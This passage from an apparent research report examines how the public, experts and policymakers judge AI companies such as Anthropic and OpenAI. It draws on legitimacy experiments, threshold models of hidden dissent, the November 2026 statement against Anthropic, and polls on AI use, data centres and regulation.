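Approval rather than criticism from experts raised the rating by 0.49 points, and approval from citizens raised it by 0.24. Being a private company lowered it by 0.23. A private company that experts approved of was therefore rated higher than a city administration that they criticised, even though the company was the less expected choice. Thaler and colleagues found no clear evidence of an additional increase when experts and citizens both approved (0.19 points, with a standard error of 0.16).

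These effects are modest. Together the three features explained 8 percent of the differences between participants' ratings. Adding participants' characteristics, such as their politics and commitment to public service, raised this to 20 percent.

The second experiment, with 1,203 people, described a COVID-19 testing and vaccination facility. It added a neutral version of each cue, in which nobody yet knew what the experts or the citizens thought, and a third kind of organisation, a private company specialising in health care. From both experiments, Thaler and colleagues conclude that categorical fit mattered most, meaning whether people expect that kind of organisation to do the job. They also conclude that endorsement mattered more than authorization, and that criticism from authorities outweighed strong endorsement, while praise from authorities made no detectable difference.

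The first experiment alone does not support that ranking, because the experts had the largest effect in it, about twice that of the citizens, and fit had the smallest. The ranking must therefore rest mostly on the vaccination study.

The neutral cues may explain the conflict. The first experiment compared approval with criticism, so it could not show which of the two had an effect. If criticism does harm and praise has no effect, criticism accounts for the whole 0.49-point difference. *Beyond Validity Cues*, a short summary by the same researchers from the Journal of Management Studies, adds that endorsement matters especially when the authorities are neutral or ambiguous, and nobody in the first experiment read about neutral experts.

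In each experiment, the researchers dropped about a fifth of the participants because their answers about propriety looked careless. Participants gave those answers after reading the article, so if the article influenced who answered oddly, dropping those people could have distorted the estimates.

Categorical fit could matter a lot for AI developers. People expect a technology company to sell software, but deciding how schools, offices and armies adopt AI is closer to what they expect of a government. This would help explain why far more voters chose Google as the company they trusted most for search than for developing AI responsibly. A developer remains a private company even if it wins contracts and commissions audits. Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, which commits it to a public purpose alongside profit, but it is unclear whether that label reduces the penalty for poor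 categorical fit.

The comparison with Germany is limited, though, because participants there could judge the private vaccination centre against a public one, which they knew and found normal. No public agency builds the most capable AI models, so people have no familiar alternative to compare OpenAI with. The penalty could therefore be smaller or larger than in the experiments.

### How silence holds and then breaks

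Hidden disagreement can last a long time and then come out all at once. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in 1978 with a simple model, in which each person acts once the number of others who have acted reaches that person's threshold.

In a hypothetical example, a university has just signed a contract with an AI company. Two of its ten department heads approve of the company. The other eight disapprove but don't want to look difficult, so each will criticize it only after a certain number of colleagues have done so. Two of them need to hear one other critic first, and the remaining six need two, three, four, five, six and seven. Since nobody will go first, nobody speaks, and the company appears to have the support of all ten.

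Then Ana accepts a job elsewhere. She no longer has anything to lose, so her threshold falls to zero and she speaks. Ben speaks next because he needed only one critic before him, and then Carla, who needed two. Her objection prompts the person who needed three, and the cascade continues until all eight have spoken.

If Carla needed three critics before speaking instead of two, and nothing else changed, Ana would still speak and Ben would still join her. No one else would, because they would all be waiting for a third critic.

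The gap between appearance and opinion can be given as a number:

divergence = share believed to approve − share who approve

A positive number means a company seems more accepted than it is. An observer who counts every silence as approval would see the following.

| What happens | Critics who speak | Share who seem to approve | Share who approve | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes first | 0 | 100% | 20% | +80 points |
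| Ana speaks, Carla needs three | 2 | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Ana speaks, Carla needs two | 8 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Private opinion is the same in every row. The number of people who speak out depends on who is willing to follow whom, so it is a poor guide to how many agree, and a verdict that seems settled can change suddenly. Real onlookers don't count every silence as approval, as the one in this example does. Thresholds for speaking out can also hide approval. Among illustrators, where most despise image generators, the few who like them may keep quiet. Approval then looks lower than it is, and the divergence is negative.

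Something like Ana's departure happened at Anthropic in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused the frontier labs of recklessness. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that two current Anthropic employees responded to his post in agreement. So few responses from so large a company could mean that few employees agreed with Coxon, or that many did and were waiting for a third colleague to speak up.

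Later reports suggest there was more disagreement than the public replies showed. On 24 November Axios published an article based on more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that employees told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, and that some insiders thought new training should stop. The report named none of these employees. Anonymity makes speaking less risky, but it also keeps worried colleagues from knowing who spoke or how many others share their worry.

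*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) uses a simulation to show how people who hide their objections could underestimate how many others share them. AI agents discussed a policy that 80 percent of the group privately opposed, and most of the opponents went along with it in the discussion. Afterwards, each opponent privately estimated the share of the group that opposed the policy. The average estimate was 66 percent among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, 49 percent on GPT-4o and 42 percent on the Chinese model Kimi-K2.7. These estimates were 14, 31 and 38 points below the actual share.

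The gap was larger for Kimi, where 94 percent of the agents conformed, than for GPT-4o-mini, where 64 percent did. Kimi's groups also never produced a cascade. The study's figure of only 0.1 percent of Kimi's agents guessing below half must be a mistake, because it is impossible if the average guess was 42 percent. The agents were language models following instructions, so the sizes of these gaps are not evidence about people. But the result shows that a false impression can arise from watching others conform, without anyone stating a falsehood about the group as a whole.

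### Measuring the gap

To measure divergence among real people, a survey has to ask the same group what they think and what share of the group they believe agrees with them, as climate policy researchers routinely do. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would do so. The divergence was −26 points, which means people greatly underestimated support for climate action.

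No known survey on AI companies or AI policy measures both people's own views and their beliefs about what others in their group think. The polls on trust, worry and motives measure only people's own views. There is some evidence that technology professionals misread what the public and members of parliament think about AI, but this doesn't show whether people misjudge the views of their own group.

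Researchers could give an AI model the polls on Anthropic and OpenAI and ask it to estimate what people think their compatriots believe about the companies, but there is no data yet to check such estimates against. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) describes a similar use of models, in which researchers had them predict what percentage of their compatriots people think are willing to act. The researchers could check these predictions against people's actual guesses, and they found that actual willingness in a country was especially important for the predictions.

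Guesses about public opinion in such a survey can mislead, because when the true share is close to 0 or 100 percent, most wrong guesses fall on the same side. Only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make the decisions about AI, so careless guesses will mostly be too high, and their average will suggest that the companies seem more accepted than they are, even if nobody is hiding their opinion. A better test would be to tell a random half of the participants the true share and see whether they become more willing than the rest to criticise a company under their own names. If they do, some had been keeping quiet because they misjudged what others think.

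The result may also depend on which group people have in mind. Newspapers report the public's distrust of AI companies every few weeks, so Americans may have a fairly accurate idea of what other Americans think. They have much less information about opinion in their own office or profession, where speaking out is also riskier. If large gaps exist, they are more likely to appear in workplaces and professions than in national samples.

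### Signals that people can take for a verdict

Widespread use of an AI company's products is likely to make the company look more accepted than it is. Without a survey, people judge what others think of a company by what they can see, and the most visible sign is how many people use its products. An employee who sees ChatGPT open on every screen in the office may well conclude that everyone there approves of OpenAI. But some users distrust AI companies, and others have the software because their employer installed it.

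One part of a government may rely on an AI developer's technology while another restricts it, and these mixed signals can change before they reach the public. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes an example from June 2026. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, had reportedly used Anthropic's model Mythos to probe its own classified networks for weaknesses. That month, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its new model.

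Most people heard a third version. A senator said a general had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours, and social media users turned this into a claim that the agency had confirmed a breach. Many readers took the test for an attack, although the agency had chosen to run it, which was if anything a sign of confidence in the tool. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of media, told Straight Arrow that clarifications rarely spread as far as the original claim.

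Investors buy shares because they expect to profit, and some buy only because they expect others to, so a successful share sale doesn't show that the public approves of a company. Anthropic's sale in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. A person can think that Anthropic has far too much power and buy its shares for that reason. Share prices can also change faster than public opinion is likely to. IBTimes UK notes that the shares fell below their initial price in early trading on 24 November, and six days later they rose by about 7 percent.

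### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Public statements come closer to a verdict, because their signers mean to pass judgement. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while racing to achieve it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

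According to the statement's introduction, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. The signers see Anthropic as different because it presents itself as the safe company. Their complaint is therefore mostly about hypocrisy. It gives no reason to think that OpenAI or Google is safer, though a reader who sees only the headline could easily think it does.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' charges, two of which rest on Anthropic's own documents. Mint reports that the company's filing for its share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. In February, Anthropic also removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. These facts are hardly in doubt, but people can disagree about whether they amount to recklessness.

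The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied for rules that serve its own interests, is harder to assess. The Center says the company tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York. Critics also attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices, because it would have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that any override should be narrow, and that the draft was meant to let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model. That power could be used against Anthropic too, which counts against a purely selfish motive. thezvi still found the federal standard too weak to justify overriding the states.

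#### Who signed

The list had about 90 names on the first day and around 430 by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. It had more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Early signatures may have attracted later ones in a cascade, or people may have heard of the list on different days and signed through the website's form, which was open to anyone. To show a cascade, the organisers would have had to randomly vary how many signatures visitors saw.

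Collecting names before publication also means that no one has to go first. If someone had privately asked the ten department heads to sign, and promised to publish only if eight did, each critic would have had seven others alongside. That would have been enough for even the most cautious of them, including in the version where Ana and Ben were left on their own.

The first signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, stressed that the signers "disagree on almost everything". Their disagreement makes the list more persuasive in one respect, because it is harder to dismiss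 as the work of a single faction.

People who sign the same text may want opposite things. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, argues that the text is vague enough for almost anyone to sign. Verdon fears that Anthropic will impose safety requirements on everybody else, while many of the safety researchers think the company is not careful enough. Meeting one group's demands would make the other angrier. The signers broadly agree that Anthropic should not have so much power, but they agree much less about what it has done wrong.

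Not every famous signer is an expert on the matter. About a dozen of the first signers are mathematicians, and others are novelists or philosophers. In legitimacy research, Pearl's signature would count as authorization because he is a recognised authority on AI, while a novelist's is closer to endorsement by a fellow citizen. Readers may not make that distinction, and a Nobel Prize in any field probably impresses most of them.

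#### Who did not sign

Hendrycks wrote that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". If he is right, the list of signatories understates the disagreement with Anthropic among the people who know it best. His organisation's newsletter explains the fear by saying that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the field's sole funders, and that its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which the share sale has made far more valuable.

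This is the most direct evidence of hidden disagreement about a frontier developer, but it is weak. It comes from the statement's organiser, who benefits if people believe it, and he gave neither names nor a number. The claim about funding also looks too strong, because the leaders of several safety organisations that need funding did sign, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI. These organisations may not depend on Anthropic's money, though. More signatures would not help the groups that do, since a funder can still hold a signature against them however many other people sign.

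People can also withhold their names for reasons other than fear. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, wrote that he considers Anthropic "power seeking" but found the statement too strong, and he publicly disagreed with part of it. Many others presumably think well of the company, but nobody collected their signatures, so even a thousand critics' names cannot show what share of any group agrees with them.

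#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and no later reply to the statement is known. Rules on what a company may say around a share sale could partly explain this. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September, after Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the company's safety policy, which the signers say Anthropic has weakened.

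Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he wanted to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety", and does not link the decision to the statement. The delay partly answers the charge of racing. It does not restore the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, because the company can end a voluntary delay at any time, and in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

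People who followed the news in November learned within two days that eminent scientists had condemned Anthropic and that investors had paid a record sum for a stake in it. Most Americans had no opinion of the company in the spring and probably noticed neither event. Thaler and colleagues' results suggest that the criticism should weigh more than the investment, but their participants read about both in one short article. Someone who reads the financial pages and someone who follows AI researchers on X could form different ideas of what everyone thinks.

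## How distrust affects use, local consent and demands for regulation

People who distrust AI companies can stop using their products, oppose their data centres or ask the government to restrain them. These responses differ in how difficult they are and in what they can change, so a person may choose one but not another. Many Americans keep using chatbots while asking for regulation.

### Why people use the products of companies they distrust

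The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens from February and March 2026. Of the respondents, 67 percent had used AI at least a few times in the previous month. Only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 42 percent expected a negative one.

Part of the explanation is that people judge a tool mainly by whether it works. Anthropic asked its respondents how well AI could do each of 14 work tasks and how much AI they wanted in their own jobs. They were more willing to use AI for the tasks they thought it did well. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research. But even for the tasks where they rated AI highest, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work.

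Giving up a chatbot in protest also achieves very little. To use invented figures, suppose 100,000 people subscribe to a chatbot that is worth $10 a month to each of them. Each subscription helps fund reckless development that costs the public $15 a month, spread evenly among the same 100,000 people. A user who cancels loses $10 and saves herself a small fraction of a cent. But when everyone subscribes, each person is $5 a month worse off than if the chatbot didn't exist. She does best by keeping her subscription and supporting a law against the reckless development. Anyone who thinks the harm comes from the industry as a whole can reason this way without hypocrisy.

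Switching to a rival is a weak protest for someone who distrusts every developer. Heavy use is therefore good evidence that people find AI useful, but not that they morally approve of the companies.

Distrust may still reduce use somewhat. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults and found a correlation of 0.41 between trust in AI companies and how often people encountered AI, whether by using it or hearing about it. The two therefore share about 17 percent of their variation. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, and no known experiment has changed people's trust in a real AI developer and then recorded whether they used its products less.

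Support for government involvement in AI extends to its heaviest users. In Anthropic's survey, about 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other people did and were less inclined to slow development down, but 74 percent of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71 percent of Americans overall.

### Opposition to data centres

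In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of respondents opposed building new data centres in their area (31 percent strongly), 21 percent were in favour and 30 percent were neutral. Since 67 percent had recently used AI, at least 16 percent had both recently used it and opposed a data centre nearby.

People can use a chatbot and still oppose a data centre near their home, even if they completely trust the AI company building it. The chatbot works just as well from a data centre 500 miles away, while the neighbours have to live with any effects on their electricity bills, water supply and view.

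Annenberg's published results don't include reasons for the opposition, though only 14 percent of respondents expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say* mentions protests by people who fear that data centres will raise energy costs. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has sought investment in data centres but called on developers to supply their own energy or pay for new generation. His proposal would address concerns about bills but not objections to AI companies.

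A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, suggests that some people object to how the companies operate (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In June, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. When the choice was between a ban and a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the data centre had required safeguards, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose the data centre.

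The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protection. None of them would lower electricity bills or save water. So roughly a third of the support for the ban (19 of 57 points) seems to have depended on how companies build and run AI. The other 38 points could reflect concern about local effects, a dislike of AI, or distrust so deep that promised safeguards make no difference.

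This division is only a rough guide. Because the wording of the ban stayed the same, the change in the alternative explains the drop, but the idea that voters were thinking about the companies is an inference. Some may have assumed that the safeguards also covered utility bills. Neither poll shows how much water matters. Researchers could measure this by describing a planned data centre and independently varying its owner, its water use and who pays for its power.

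### How much regulation Americans want

Anthropic found that 71 percent of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats, 69 percent of independents and 68 percent of Republicans. However, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two of the eight areas Anthropic asked about, privacy (56 percent) and child safety (52 percent). When respondents picked up to three ways to make sure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth, but only 27 percent chose slowing development for safety.

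Anthropic is one of the companies the public was judging. It decided what to ask and what to publish, and it linked the results to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous AI. Evidence that the public wants rules is useful to a company that says it wants them too. But YouGov did the fieldwork, and Anthropic also published the unflattering result that Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI less than they trusted any other institution on its list.

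Pollsters with less at stake found similar demand for regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8 percent said it had done too much. Even among the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 percent said the government had done too little.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports still higher support. In June, 89 percent of 1,690 adults supported making companies publish safety test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. These results include no undecided people, but a third or more said they weren't sure when Verasight allowed that answer on other AI safety questions. The 55 percent who strongly supported publishing test results are probably a better measure of firm support.

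It is harder to show that distrust of the companies causes this demand. Bullock and colleagues compared people with the same demographics and the same trust in government and AI technology. Those with one standard deviation more trust in AI companies showed 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development and 0.11 less for bans on advanced AI. Among people who also saw AI as equally dangerous, the link with slowing development fell to 0.14 and the link with bans disappeared.

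Distrusting the companies may make AI seem more dangerous, in which case the smaller figures understate the effect of distrust. Or fear of AI may make people both distrust the companies and want restrictions, in which case the larger figures overstate it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. After accounting for perceived risk, they found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Agreeing that AI requires regulation is a much weaker position than supporting a slowdown or ban, and average agreement was already 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who trust the companies may want rules almost as often as those who don't, but prefer milder ones. That would reconcile the two studies, though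 they also differ in date, countries and wording.

### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, which gives causal evidence about the kind of rules people prefer. Participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The researchers randomly varied each proposal's purpose, who would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

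The table shows how much more often people chose proposals with the more popular version of each feature. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the gap for safety as roughly four times the other two, so the figures for those two are approximate. The last column is calculated from the gaps.

| Feature | More popular version | Gap in percentage points | Share won when the two proposals differed on this feature |
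|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety, over innovation | 12 | About 60% |
| Developed by | Governments, over technology firms | About 3 | About 53% |
| Level | International, over national | About 3 | About 53% |

The last column is needed because the two proposals in a pair often had the same developer, and then the developer couldn't affect the choice. Three features with two versions each give eight possible proposals. No pair contained two identical proposals, so each proposal had seven possible rivals, four of them with a different developer. Dividing the gap by that share gives the gap in the pairs where the developers differed:

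3 ÷ (4/7) = 5.25 points, or roughly 53 percent against 47

People evidently cared more about the purpose of the rules than about who wrote them. The features had nearly independent effects, so the effects can be added. Averaged over the two levels, people would choose a safety proposal from technology firms about 54.5 percent of the time (50 + 6 − 1.5) and an innovation proposal from governments about 45.5 percent of the time (50 − 6 + 1.5).

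The preference for governments over firms came from participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Participants as a whole had no clear preference about rules for the workplace. The preference for safety was more widespread, although in China it fell just short of statistical significance.

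The preference for governments also grew after the first topic. Participants saw the three topics in random order, and the gap was 4 points larger for the second and 2.9 points larger for the third than for the first. If the gap averaged 3 points, it was about 0.7 points for the first topic (3 − (0 + 4 + 2.9)/3). People may have thought harder about who should write the rules as they went on, or they may have settled into a habit to get through the task.

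Every proposal in the experiment was for regulation, and the descriptions did not say who would enforce it, so the small gap between governments and firms doesn't show that people would be almost as happy to let AI companies police themselves. When the AI Policy Institute asked American voters, 62 percent preferred government-led standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones. Voters also preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review, by 65 percent to 22. These questions isolate the choice between government and companies, but the institute campaigns on the subject, and support for federal oversight in its poll ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording.

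Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment who trusted technology firms more had a weaker preference for governments to write the rules, but even they slightly preferred governments. The researchers did not randomise trust, so this finding is correlational.

### Six possible operators of advanced AI

Participants in that experiment could choose only between governments and firms. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that offered a longer list of options to 2,000 American adults. It was conducted in March and April 2025 on a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48 percent answered 10 and 78 percent answered 6 or more.

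Respondents then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose one of the six options in the table picked one of the two kinds of partnership.

Sargent and colleagues estimated how people's other opinions were related to their choice. The table shows their results converted into odds ratios. A figure of 1.23 means that with each extra point on the ten-point scale, the odds of choosing that option instead of "none of the above" were 1.23 times as high.

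| Option | Each extra point of importance given to monitoring | Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | No clear link |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Public-private partnership | No clear link | No clear link |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| No oversight | 0.73 | No clear link |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | No clear link |

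These odds ratios multiply with each point on the scale, so someone who rated the importance of monitoring at 10 had about 1.23⁵ = 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership as someone who rated it at 5. People who wanted monitoring most were less likely to choose private firms, while people who worried about China were more likely to choose them. The same person can have both concerns. The results are correlations and don't show that either concern caused the choice.

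The researchers interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but someone who distrusts every institution on the list would also choose it, and the survey can't distinguish the two. The question also asked who should run advanced AI, not who should regulate it. A respondent who wanted OpenAI to operate its models and a public agency to inspect them would have had no way to say so.

Support for multinational partnerships may also be weaker than it looks. *AI Governance*, from Fathom, an American nonprofit that promotes AI governance, found that support for international coordination on highly advanced AI dropped sharply when respondents were told that the United States would give up some control. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules.

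### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

Americans trust their government on AI little more than they trust the companies. In Anthropic's survey, 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 19 percent trusted state and local government. Since 71 percent wanted government involved, at least 32 percent (71 − 20 − 19) wanted this without saying that they trusted either level of government.

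People who distrust companies also tend to distrust government. When Bullock and colleagues asked how much people trusted each of them as a part of AI systems, the two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.68.

Some people may want the government to regulate AI because they distrust it less than they distrust AI companies. In the Verasight survey, 49 percent said the government should have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 16 percent said the companies should. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. Most people may therefore have a view about who should decide in general but not about particular decisions.

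Others may want the government to make sure that someone else can judge. Anthropic found that 43 percent trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, about twice the share that trusted any kind of government. Fathom found that Americans trusted independent experts and nonprofits most to ensure safeguards, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. But experts can't examine an unreleased model or stop its release unless a company agrees or a law compels it. Someone who wants experts to judge can therefore consistently want the government to give them that power, even with little faith in the government's own judgement.

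Economists have also found that distrust and regulation go together outside AI. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found more rules about opening a business where people distrusted each other more. Distrust accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in these rules. International surveys also showed that distrustful people wanted more state control of the economy even when they knew their government was corrupt.

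Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people cheat or pollute when they go into business, and some officials take bribes. Voters who expect a lot of harm from unrestrained businesses prefer a corrupt regulator to none, because it still prevents some of the harm. The model also implies that regulation can discourage trust, so a society may remain stuck with heavy regulation and widespread distrust. The evidence for the link between distrust and regulation is correlational, and the link did not hold among poor countries. But the argument seems to apply to AI, where a flawed inspector may be better than none if an uninspected AI model could do serious harm.

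Bullock and colleagues seem to contradict this by reporting that people who trust government more support AI restrictions more. Their main analysis compared people with equal trust in companies and AI technology, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down. Without that adjustment, the same measure was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.05). On the simple question about trusting governments, people with more trust tended to support slowing AI less (a correlation of −0.28).

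The main measure also combined trust with whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI and could enforce the rules effectively. Its positive link with support for restrictions may therefore reflect confidence that regulation would work more than trust in the people in charge. Citizens who dislike their government may still want it to act, but they have less reason to if they think it is powerless.

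### Whether voluntary commitments reduce the demand for law

If people want laws because they doubt that AI companies will restrain themselves, visible self-restraint might reduce that demand. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this idea for environmental rules in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They found that fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced support for stricter government regulation among voters, activists and government officials.

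Malhotra (2019) explains the method with the example of plastic packaging. The researchers asked people whether they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. The alternative varied in whether companies promised containers with 70 or 30 percent recycled content, and whether all or half of the companies took part.

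In the researchers' simulations, the share of the industry taking part mattered more than the strictness of the standards. Supporters of regulation won in 68 percent of cases if companies did nothing, 16 percent if the whole industry adopted weak standards, and 4 percent if it adopted strict ones. Strict standards in only part of the industry seem to have made little difference, though Malhotra's wording on this point is garbled. He concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". Participants who answer the same question twice may guess what the researchers expect, which could exaggerate the overall effect but is less likely to explain the difference between broad and narrow programmes.

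*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), a Swiss survey experiment on how companies behave in other countries, also suggests that voluntary action by companies can weaken public demand for regulation. No known experiment has tested this for frontier AI developers. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred required review to voluntary review, but this doesn't show whether fewer of them would want a law if a voluntary scheme were already working.

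If the environmental findings also apply to AI, a weak limit accepted by every frontier developer would reduce demand for regulation more than a strict limit at one company. The common capability limits OpenAI proposed would therefore be more likely to reduce that demand than Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, whatever either company intends.

The effect may be smaller for AI, because outsiders can rarely check what a company has done with an unreleased model, whereas an inspector can measure the recycled content of a bottle. The public is also suspicious of what the industry proposes. In the Verasight survey, 43 percent thought the rules that AI companies had suggested were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. That question was about proposed regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about voluntary promises.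 A voluntary commitment could even increase the demand for law, by drawing attention to a danger and showing that companies can afford to deal with it.

Voluntary commitments could weaken the pressure for AI laws even if most of the public never hears of the commitments. Few citizens will read a developer's safety policy, but activists and officials who work on AI are much more likely to, and activists and officials both became less demanding in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments.

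## How policymakers judge AI companies and what they do about it

Unlike other citizens, an official who thinks an AI company has too much power can write a rule, open an investigation or refuse a contract. Few officials can examine an AI model themselves, so they rely on people who can, many of whom work for the companies. Elected officials also answer to voters who distrust the industry. When officials invite a chief executive to testify or buy a company's products, they give the company legitimacy, whatever they privately think of it.

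### What officials have told researchers

Most surveys of officials ask about AI rather than about the companies that build it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of US counties, municipalities and townships before and after ChatGPT's release, reaching 524 in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The table shows the percentage who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

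| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 74 |
| Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 |

The overall rise of 18 points is about three times what chance could easily produce in samples of this size. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events. Across both surveys, 52 percent of the officials said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent said they would feel adequately informed. These figures are old, but they show that many officials wanted regulation before they felt informed enough to write it.

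For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Respondents ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked academics, the federal government and international bodies higher than Republicans did, but the two parties ranked academics about equally on specific questions, such as AI's ethical effects.

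A legislator who doesn't trust Google may still want to hear from it, for instance because Google knows which parts of a bill are unworkable. Only 8 percent of Republican legislators favoured self-regulation, while 53 percent preferred light government oversight and 38 percent formal regulation. Among Democrats, 67 percent preferred formal regulation. All these figures are rough because only about 2 percent of the legislators surveyed replied, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

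Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators treated witnesses. In Colorado in 2021, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed it. It won more Republican votes than the insurance bill. The academics' support may have made it easier for Republicans to vote for the bill, but the difference could equally be because it restrained police forces and public schools rather than private firms.

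Congressional aides draft much of federal law. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 percent of them want a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI rather than a single federal mandate. This figure is weak evidence because the institute was reporting another organisation's survey and did not say how many aides were polled or how the pollster found them.

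Policymakers also want different information from AI companies than users do. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run between October 2025 and April 2026, of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it into products and 56 policymakers (people who work on AI policy or advise on it). Policymakers placed more importance than the other two groups on information about training data, effects on society and independent audits. Users cared more about seeing the sources behind an answer.

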